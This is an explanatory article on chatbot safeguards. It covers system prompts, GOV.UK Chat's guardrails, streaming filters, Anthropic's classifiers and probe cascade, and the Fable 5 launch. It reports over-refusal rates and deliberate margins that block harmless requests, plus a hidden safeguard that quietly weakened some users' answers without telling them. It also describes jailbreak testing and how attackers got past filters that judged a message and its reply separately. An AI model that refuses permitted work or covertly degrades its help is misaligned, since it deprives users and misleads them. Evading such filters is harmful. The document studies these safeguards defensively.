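Some of the instructions behind this improvement are specific. Shortly before launch, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging it. The company added wording to steer the model away from calling self-harm effective, even when the user does. Anthropic also instructs the model to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder, and to replace a discontinued helpline with a working one. A developer can make such changes in days, without retraining the model.

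The system prompt also made the model refuse more benign requests, though not in every area. On disordered eating, the share of harmless replies rose from 95.69% to 99.43%, and the model still refused no benign requests. On suicide and self-harm, the share of harmless replies rose from 99.30% to 100%, but refusals of benign requests rose from zero to 0.45%.

Even a low rate of needless refusals can affect more people than the harmful replies prevented. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 1,000 of them harmful, and Anthropic's overall rates apply. The system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause about 337 needless refusals. Many developers would accept that trade-off if the harmful replies were dangerous enough. A needless refusal does little harm if the user can rephrase the question, but more if the user is in distress and gives up.

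After trying to make GPT-4o less flattering in 2025, however, OpenAI wrote that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's replies less than further training does. Flattery and refusal are different problems, and this finding is compatible with the Fable 5.1 result. Fable 5.1 already handled about 95% of the harmful requests well, so the prompt may mainly have affected close decisions that training had not settled.

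The improvement also does not carry over automatically to other companies' products, because a business that builds a chatbot on the bare model has to write its own instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. Good scores on single messages also do not guarantee good conduct later in a conversation. Reviewers found that in long conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

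Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, in November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi saw "noticeable slippage" on some of its harmlessness measures, though most rates were still very high, and suspected that the model was right in many of the disputed cases and had been misgraded. In early testing, its filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

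### Different boundaries for different users

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra also improved on both kinds of error without the help of filters. OpenAI adds that the model was less likely to attach excessive or judgmental caveats to its answers, a fault that does not show up in a count of refusals. The company built these tests from real conversations in which its existing models had done poorly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use and cannot meaningfully be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

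A model's refusals can also depend on who sent the message. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom its systems have flagged as potentially high risk. For example, the model may refuse a flagged user's question about computer security but answer the same question from someone else.

OpenAI also trained the model to follow stricter rules with users under 18, so that these rules do not depend only on checks outside the model. When the system indicates that a user is probably a teenager, the model should not engage in romantic role play, encourage dangerous challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. On difficult test cases, GPT-6 Astra followed these rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas tested, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted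 goods and dangerous activities.

A developer can also move its model's refusal boundary to make up for a weakness elsewhere. Citing OpenAI's system card, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI also planned to limit a version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small group of separately approved users.

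The main advantage of these adjustments over a uniform policy is that they use information a single message does not contain. But they depend on the flag being accurate. An ordinary user who is refused by mistake will probably get an answer to the next question, while a security researcher whom the system has wrongly marked as high risk may be refused day after day, and may never learn that colleagues who ask the same questions get answers.

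## How does a filter decide to replace a reply?

Training doesn't prevent every harmful reply, so many developers use separate software to check what the model writes. GOV.UK Chat, built by the UK's Government Digital Service, has one of the simplest documented checks. It isn't an open-ended chatbot, because it was built to answer only from official guidance on GOV.UK. But users can type whatever they like, and its developers have published how they chose their safeguards.

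### A second model call checks the finished answer

GOV.UK Chat uses a language model to draft an answer, then sends the draft to a language model again with a numbered list of rules. The rules exclude, for example, personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. If the draft breaks none of them, the check returns "False | None". If it breaks the third and fourth, the check returns "True" and the numbers 3 and 4, which the software matches to the names of the rules, as *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* explains. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official public record of the system, confirms that users receive an answer only after it has passed this check.

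Two other checks run on the question. Simple pattern-matching rejects any question that contains an email address, phone number or card number. A separate model call then decides whether the question is a jailbreak attempt.

The team added the check on answers in July 2024, after red-teaming exposed problems that it did not think better instructions to the chatbot could fix. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of the decision, lists three designs. One used a separate model call for each rule, which would have made it easy to see which rule an answer had broken but would have added cost and delay. Another put all the rules into a single call, which would be faster and cheaper but harder to inspect, and the long prompt might cause mistakes. The third used a model trained specially for the job, which would probably be more accurate but required a large set of examples and retraining.

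The team chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had tested well for accuracy and used fewer resources, and the team had a deadline for a live pilot. The team stopped work on the specially trained model, so it never found out whether that design would have been better. It planned to watch false positives closely, since they would block useful answers, and judged some misses acceptable in a closed pilot.

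GOV.UK Chat now runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two pilots and made 508 jailbreak attempts, all of which the guardrails stopped. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate as high as 0.6% could still produce 508 failures in a row about one time in twenty. The count also includes only the attempts that someone recognised. Outside testers found the system resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail. The service opened to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, after a quiet release in which more than 7,800 people used it (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026).

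Checking a finished answer makes the user wait longer for it. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, though the check accounts for only part of that. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers, and they liked seeing the start of an answer before the rest was ready. The Government Digital Service is considering showing answers this way, but it would have to redesign some of the guardrails first.

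### Judging a reply that is still being written

Most large chatbots stream their replies, showing each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it. A filter that waits for the end of the reply can therefore only remove text that the user may already have read.

A filter that acts sooner has less text on which to base its decision. Suppose a programmer asks how to stop a program that another program has started, and the correct answer begins "To kill a child process". The first four words seem to be about killing a child, and only the fifth shows that the sentence is about software. A filter that checks the reply after four words must either risk a false alarm or wait for more text.

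Developers can choose how much text to collect before each check. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging every token leads to unstable decisions, frequent false alarms and many checks, and proposes checking and releasing a reply one sentence at a time. The user waits slightly longer, and the filter can judge each sentence as a whole, but still without the text that follows. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common faults of streaming filters to this missing context: they block sensitive but harmless replies, and they are weaker against jailbreaks.

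Researchers also disagree about whether a streaming filter should estimate if the text is already harmful or if it is likely to become so. Alibaba's Qwen team took the first approach in Qwen3Guard, a family of filters that other developers can download. To find where harm begins in a training example, the team cut the reply off after each token and had several models write continuations. They marked harm as starting at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the text so far as unsafe. The second condition matters because some models will continue even an innocent opening in a harmful way.

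*Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead trains a filter to forecast how harmful the likely continuations of a reply are. In its tests, this filter's interventions were more timely, and it missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable filter trained to find the point where harm starts. A filter that acts on a forecast could in principle replace a harmless reply, since a harmless reply can begin the same way as a harmful one.

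A filter can lose fairly little accuracy by judging partial text. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version's F1 score was about two points lower on average than the score of the version that reads complete text. The team also asked people to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 replies. In about 86% of cases, the filter first raised an alarm within that sentence. In the rest, it raised the alarm earlier, later or not at all.

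### How Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its filters from the start to work on replies as they stream. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it probably would not act on a question about sleeping tablets.

The researchers began with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content the filters should allow and block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list of allowed content is as important as the list of blocked content because, without examples of ordinary chemistry, a filter could learn to treat any mention of chemicals as suspicious.

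GOV.UK Chat gives its rules to a general-purpose model each time it checks an answer. Anthropic instead used its rules to produce training data for its filter. A version of Claude that had not been trained to avoid harm wrote requests covering each category in the rules, then wrote harmful and harmless replies to them. The researchers removed accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests written by contractors. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real users to supply them.

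The team trained two filters on this data. The input filter read the user's message, and the output filter read the reply as it appeared, without the message. After each token, the output filter estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If any estimate exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the reply.

Because a single high estimate is enough to end a reply, what counts in practice is the highest estimate so far. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the estimates after each token, then after t tokens the system compares

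max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

with the threshold. An estimate that rises to 0.9 and falls back to 0.1 has already stopped the reply if the threshold is 0.8. Training on this maximum alone was unstable, since each example then taught the filter only about its highest-scoring token. The researchers therefore began by training on every estimate separately and moved gradually to the maximum.

### What the first filters achieved

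Anthropic was mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous subject. Sharma and colleagues illustrate why with a simple calculation. Suppose a novice has to complete a series of steps, and an unguarded model gives a 95% chance of success at each. With the filters in place, they assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time, and that a partial answer gives a 50% chance of success. The chance per step is then

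0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

If the chance of completing each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing all 20 steps falls from about 36% (0.95²⁰) to about 0.5% (0.77²⁰). The researchers offer this only as an illustration. A real novice could ask again after a failed step, which would make the filters less effective than the calculation suggests.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, offering up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. Nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Under a stricter standard that required close to the full detail, the most successful participant got answers to six of the ten across all their attempts.

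The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, a rate that would make a chatbot unusable. The 3,000 hours of testing therefore showed that filters could be very hard to beat, but left open whether this was possible in a practical product.

One report first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the output filter had correctly flagged the reply. A programming error in the surrounding software had then let up to 128 more tokens through.

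The team made a more practical version by rewriting the constitution to cover only chemical weapons, expanding the list of harmless content and using a smaller model for the filters. It tested this version with automatically generated jailbreak attempts, which it had first checked against a model with no training to avoid harm. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with its ordinary training and 4.4% of the time with the filters added. In a separate check of 10,000 replies to such attempts, the output filter would have stopped 117 only after harmful text had reached the user.

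The filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, as expected for a chemical weapons filter. Although the filters almost never find anything, they add a lot of computation, increasing the amount needed to run the model by 23.7%.

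In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. It held for five days, but by the end four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company pointed out that participants got immediate automatic feedback on their answers, which a real attacker would lack, and that it had deliberately left the filters unchanged all week.

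### Why the filters had to read both sides

In January 2026, Anthropic described a redesigned system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had tested the older design further and found that attackers could get past it when the harm was apparent only from the message and reply together. The input filter checked only the message and the output filter only the reply, so both could classify their text correctly and still let a harmful exchange through.

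The same problem arises in ordinary conversation. "About twenty should be enough" is harmless as a reply to someone buying balloons but dangerous as a reply to someone asking about sleeping tablets.

Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the user's message and then scores the reply in batches of tokens, using the message as context. The researchers did not need to train it specially. They let an existing input filter keep reading after the model began to reply.

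Testers submitted about 695,000 attempts against the older design and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found two in about 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate for the older design. Computation rose by 50% because a larger model now had to read every reply as well as every message.

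### A cheap check on everything

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large filter on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues next put a smaller filter in front of the exchange classifier, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller filter checked everything and passed on only what looked suspicious.

Many false alarms from the small filter were acceptable because it never blocked anything itself. An ordinary chemistry question that set it off would go to the larger filter for a closer reading, and the user would still get an answer if that filter found nothing wrong. The small filter sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system cost less than a fifth as much to run as the exchange classifier alone. The small filter accounted for about 77% of that cost because it had to read everything.

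The final design replaced it with a probe. As a language model works through a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token. A separate filter has to read the text from scratch and compute its own. A probe uses the ones that the chatbot's model has already produced. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score:

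z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are the activations and training sets the w's and b. The researchers estimate that, for one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model as a filter would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

The score z is a log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm, positive numbers mean more and negative numbers less. Scores for single tokens jump about, and the name of a poison might produce a spike in an innocent history lesson. The researchers therefore trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is

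(8 − 15 × 2) ÷ 16 ≈ −1.4,

which is still on the harmless side. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this takes less memory.

Training a probe for streaming raised another difficulty. Each training exchange had a single label, but two exchanges can open identically and only one turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore weighted errors most heavily where the probe gave its highest scores. The probe then received almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm.

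On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone did almost as well as the larger filter, and averaging their scores did better than either. The researchers attribute the gain to less correlated errors. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other.

OpenAI also uses a check that needs little compute to decide what to examine more closely. Its biology check detects only whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm. A subject check is presumably harder to evade when the conversation is about biology, but it sends every innocent biology question to the filter that needs more compute.

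### One exchange through the cascade

Suppose a nursing student asks Claude how nerve agents affect the body and how hospitals treat people exposed to them. The scores and thresholds below are invented, but the steps and weights come from the final system.

As Claude writes, the probe scores each token. In the passage on how the poison acts, its running average reaches 1.0, equivalent to a 73% chance of harm. If the threshold for a closer look is 0, the system now calls the larger filter, which reads the student's question and the reply so far. It sees a medical question with a medical answer and returns a score of −3.0, or about 5%. The system combines the two scores:

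0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × (−3.0) = −0.80.

That corresponds to a 31% chance of harm. If the threshold for blocking is 1.0, the reply continues.

Now suppose the user asks how to make the agent, and Claude starts to explain. The probe gives 3.0 and the larger filter 4.0, so the combined score is

0.55 × 3.0 + 0.45 × 4.0 = 3.45,

or about 97%. The system stops the reply, and what the user sees instead depends on the product.

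The larger filter can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it only checks exchanges whose probe score reaches the first threshold. The developer therefore has to set that threshold low, even though this means many unnecessary second checks. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed on about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges, and the system flagged 50.

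### What 1,700 hours of attacks established

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Compute is how much computation the filters use relative to the older design, which the team rebuilt for the comparison.

| Design | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
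| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small filter first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, which is little enough that a developer can leave the filter running on everything.

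How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 points, which came from a different set of rules and a small sample. The final system refused about a third fewer queries than the older design as rebuilt for the new study, but slightly more than the two intermediate systems. The company describes the new 0.05% rate as refusals of harmless queries, but the study defines it as the share of all queries refused, some of which may have been harmful.

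Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. One discovery is too few to estimate a rate precisely, so the evidence on security is weaker than one might expect from the hours of testing. If attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is higher than the rate for the oldest design. Even if the final system were no better than the cascade before it, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

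The attempts were not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from earlier failures. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between rounds of testing, and the designs protected different versions of Claude. Every filter faced the same attacks in the 7,000 recorded exchanges, so those results support the claim that adding a probe helps, but the attackers had not been trying to beat a probe.

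According to a footnote in the study, participants in the reward programme found no single attack on the earlier cascade that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system could have the same weakness, which is the best reason for caution. Still, the 1,736 hours of testing show that a capable and well-paid attacker is unlikely to break it in an afternoon, which should deter many people from trying.

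### Filters that anyone can download

Anthropic does not offer its Constitutional Classifiers separately for other companies to add to their own chatbots. A small business that rents a model from a large developer often gets some filtering with it. A business that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, has to add its own filtering. François and colleagues found that the available tools often duplicate one another and do not work well together.

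Most of these tools are guard models, which are language models trained to label messages and replies as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) lists many current ones, including these.

| Guard model | Released | Parameters | Explains its verdicts | Accepts the developer's own categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 12 billion | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | No | No |
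| Nemotron guard (Nvidia) | 2025 | 8 billion | No | Yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 2025 | 20 billion | Yes | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | Yes | Yes |

The last column is open to dispute, because *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes the original Llama Guard as reading a list of categories that the developer can replace.

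On clear-cut cases, good guard models are about as accurate as much larger general models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 filters from 17 developers, including guard models and general models simply asked to judge a text, as in GOV.UK Chat. The best of each kind caught 93–96% of harmful content with few false alarms, and the guard models were typically about five times faster. The test left out borderline cases, however, so accuracy is likely to be lower on real traffic. General models were usually better at recognising jailbreak attempts, but the leading commercial ones cost ten to a hundred times as much for that task.

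Even a free guard model costs money to run, because most have at least a billion parameters and need a graphics processor to work at a reasonable speed. On an ordinary processor, a single check can take seconds, which would be especially awkward for a chatbot that streams its replies.

A developer who adopts a guard model also adopts someone else's idea of what is unsafe. Qwen3Guard labels messages "controversial" when reasonable policies differ on them, and the developer can treat these as safe or unsafe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 90.8 on one public set of test messages when it treated controversial messages as unsafe and 76.3 when it treated them as safe. On another set, which OpenAI had labelled more permissively, the order reversed, with scores of 68.3 and 80.7. Which setting is more accurate depends on how the test messages were labelled.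 A helpline for drug users and a homework app for children would need different settings, and a high score on a public test is little help in choosing a guard model for either.

Filters can also perform worse in some languages than in others. In the Qwen team's tests on chatbot replies, Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic, while the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 78.4 and 77.2. The Qwen team was testing a competitor's product, but bias is unlikely to explain such a large gap between languages within that product. A developer with users in several languages needs to test the filter in each language.

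Small developers can get some of the benefits Anthropic gained from its probe. *PGuard* (2026), published in November, compares filters that read the protected model's internal signals with separate guard models, and presents a new signal-reading filter for open-weight models. A company that runs its own copy of a model can see those signals, but one that rents access to a closed model usually receives only the text and must rely on the owner to build the probe.

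Maintenance is harder for a small developer to replace. Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards in the first red-teaming programme alone, and it can retrain its filters when someone finds a weakness. A small developer usually has to wait for the next release of a guard model, while an attacker can download the current one and test attacks on it in private.

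## What does the user get when a filter fires, and how much harmless talk is blocked?

When a filter flags an exchange, the chatbot still has to show the user a message. A pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning would see the same message, so an explanation that helps the pharmacist rephrase a question also helps the poisoner look for gaps in the filter.

### What each response gives away

The simplest response is a stock refusal, a fixed message in place of the reply. Companies that build on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface get something close to this by default. The system blocks the request and returns a reason with a category attached, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5. This tells honest users that a filter blocked their request and roughly why, but gives them no help. Someone trying to misuse the chatbot gets the same information and can keep changing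 the message until the refusals stop. A vaguer notice would slow that person down, but honest users would not know why they were blocked.

With a fallback, the honest user and the misuser both get an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes this setup for two of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A notice tells the user that the model has switched, and a label shows which model wrote the reply. The honest user usually gets a decent answer and knows that a better model might have improved on it. The misuser also learns that the filter fired, but gets only the weaker model's help.

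Even a visible fallback can confuse users. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text that the user never typed can set them off. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and it may fall back again because the flagged text is still there. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters stop before any reply appears. It limits these charges to the categories with the fewest false positives, including biology, but biologists still pay when the filter flags them by mistake.

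In September 2025, OpenAI began sending individual ChatGPT messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a stricter model without notifying the user, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*. ChatGPT disclosed the switch only if the user asked. One user's tests found that harmless personal messages often triggered it, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona. Someone writing about a bereavement might notice a change of tone without knowing why. Hiding the switch gives less information to people trying to misuse the chatbot, but users identified the substitute model anyway, so the secrecy worked best on people who had no reason to look for a switch.

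Combining a warning with a suspension makes a filter harder to probe. The Indian Express (2026) reported that OpenAI announced this response on 16 November 2026 for people who try to make ChatGPT produce sexual material involving children. The user sees a warning that points to specialised help with stopping such behaviour, and loses access to the account for 24 hours. OpenAI permanently bans repeat offenders. A misuser learns that the company has connected the attempt to an account, and must wait a day before testing the filter again. A user flagged by mistake loses a day's access for every purpose and faces a grave accusation.

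Other people may also learn of a flag. OpenAI now notifies parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over its policy on acts of violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. That could get the teenager help early, but a mistaken notice would be hard for them to ignore.

Software can also end the conversation, as Microsoft's did in 2023 when people asked Bing chat about its feelings. Unlike replacing one reply, this removes the earlier messages that may have caused the model to misbehave. An honest user learns that the subject is off limits and loses the discussion so far. Someone trying to misuse the chatbot learns this too and can open a new conversation, but without any groundwork laid in the old one.

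### Why most flags can be wrong

How severe a response should be depends partly on how many flags are correct. Suppose that 100 of a million exchanges are harmful. A filter catches 95 of them and flags only 0.05% of the harmless ones, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refused. There are 999,900 harmless exchanges, so it flags

999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 500

of them. Of the 595 flags in total, 95 are correct, or 16%. In general, if q is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r the filter's recall and f the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, the share of correct flags is

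rq ÷ (rq + f(1 − q)).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| The filter catches every harmful exchange | 100 | 500 | 17% |
| The filter flags a tenth as many harmless exchanges | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| 1,000 exchanges in the million are harmful | 950 | 500 | 66% |
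| Only 10 exchanges in the million are harmful | 9 or 10 | 500 | 2% |

Cutting the false positive rate helps far more than perfect recall, which barely helps because nearly all the mistaken flags come from the enormous number of harmless exchanges.

Under the original figures, a fallback gives a somewhat weaker answer in 500 harmless exchanges, whereas a 24-hour suspension could lock out up to 500 innocent people to punish at most 95 guilty ones. A suspension therefore needs a much more precise filter. OpenAI may have one for sexual material involving children, since few innocent requests resemble the ones it is meant to catch.

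Repeated flags against one account are weaker evidence of bad intent than they would be if the filter's errors were independent. In that case, the filter would flag both of two given harmless exchanges only once in four million pairs. But a toxicology nurse whose question triggers the filter on Monday will probably ask something similar on Tuesday, so waiting for a second flag before punishing anyone may not protect her.

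The overall rate also does not show which users the errors affect. If all 500 mistakes fall among 5,000 harmless exchanges about poisons, the filter blocks a tenth of those exchanges and no harmless conversation on other subjects.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false positives than this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In April it had limited an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with extra filters to make it safe for the public.

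The filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the large-scale use of one model's answers to train another. When a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic's earlier biology filters blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. The company was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because the new models could do more scientific work. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

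The filter sometimes fired on plainly harmless messages. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Silicon Canals reported fallbacks on questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines. The filter also flagged sessions in which a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling had written only "Hello". The researcher was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can read a project's files, so the filter may have reacted to those files.

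A product can hardly work for some people even if the average fallback rate is under 5%. Suppose 4% of users are biologists who get a fallback in every session, and everyone else gets one in 1% of sessions. If they all use the model equally often, the average is 4.96%.

Many of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes the filters less likely to miss a harmful request. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past a filter may reach only harmless material. Fable 5's margin was much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches.

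### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 had another safeguard, which Anthropic disclosed on page 13 of a 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the computing systems that train them. Users received no notice and no fallback when it fired. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic altered the prompt, adjusted the model's internal activity or used a lightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

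Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers' work on equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but a contract would not stop the developers most willing to break that rule.

People who disagreed about much else reacted fiercely. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters, even frustrating ones. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned", and asked why AI research did not get the same visible fallback as biology. He suspected the measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's lead than with safety.

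Goldman (2026) collected other objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of people who think AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while obstructing everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared the limits would hold back medical researchers whose work involved AI.

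Secrecy also made the errors worse for the people they affected. A biologist who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, complain or try another company's model, but an engineer who gets a subtly weakened answer may spend a week building on it. Critics worried that academics could no longer measure the model reliably, since a poor score might reflect a hidden safeguard rather than the model's ability.

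The safeguard could harm users whose requests it never affected. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argued that a measure affecting 0.03% of requests can make a far larger share of users suspicious whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. Anthropic's estimate of the affected traffic did not include this effect.

### Anthropic's apology and its reasons

Anthropic reversed the policy on the evening of 10 June, the day after launch. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests did. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman.

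*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be targeted more narrowly, which had let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives. Making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives until the filters improved.

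This explanation is credible, because any notice of a fallback gives an attacker feedback. Users soon discussed publicly what did and did not trigger Fable 5's filters, though some were probably joking. But Anthropic had counted how many people it would wrongly restrict and given too little weight to how restricting them in secret would affect them. Most users would probably tolerate ten mistakes they can see more easily than one they can never detect.

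Interconnects credited Anthropic with reversing quickly but thought the broken trust was only partly repaired. Willison would have preferred the company to drop the restriction on AI development altogether. Making the filter visible also does not resolve Howard's objection, because Anthropic can still use the full model for its own research.

### Was a heavily filtered model better than none?

thezvi made the best case for the launch. Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unfiltered Mythos 5, so the realistic alternative was Opus 4.8. Someone whose requests fall back 5% of the time gets the stronger model for the other 95%, and without Fable 5 that person would have had the weaker model all the time. Anthropic later estimated that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

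This argument is nearly decisive for a novelist or an accountant. Even a biologist who constantly ran into fallbacks could still use Opus 4.8, as before. But the argument does not justify the hidden safeguard, because users who received weakened answers could not know that they might do better with another model.

It also covers only Fable 5's users. If the filters failed, a release could harm people who never used the model, so the case depends on how well the filters resisted attack. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results are good evidence that the filters were hard to break, but Anthropic thinks that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible.

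### The filters after launch

Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new cybersecurity filter that blocked a reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The filter also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so some programmers found Fable 5 more restrictive than at launch.

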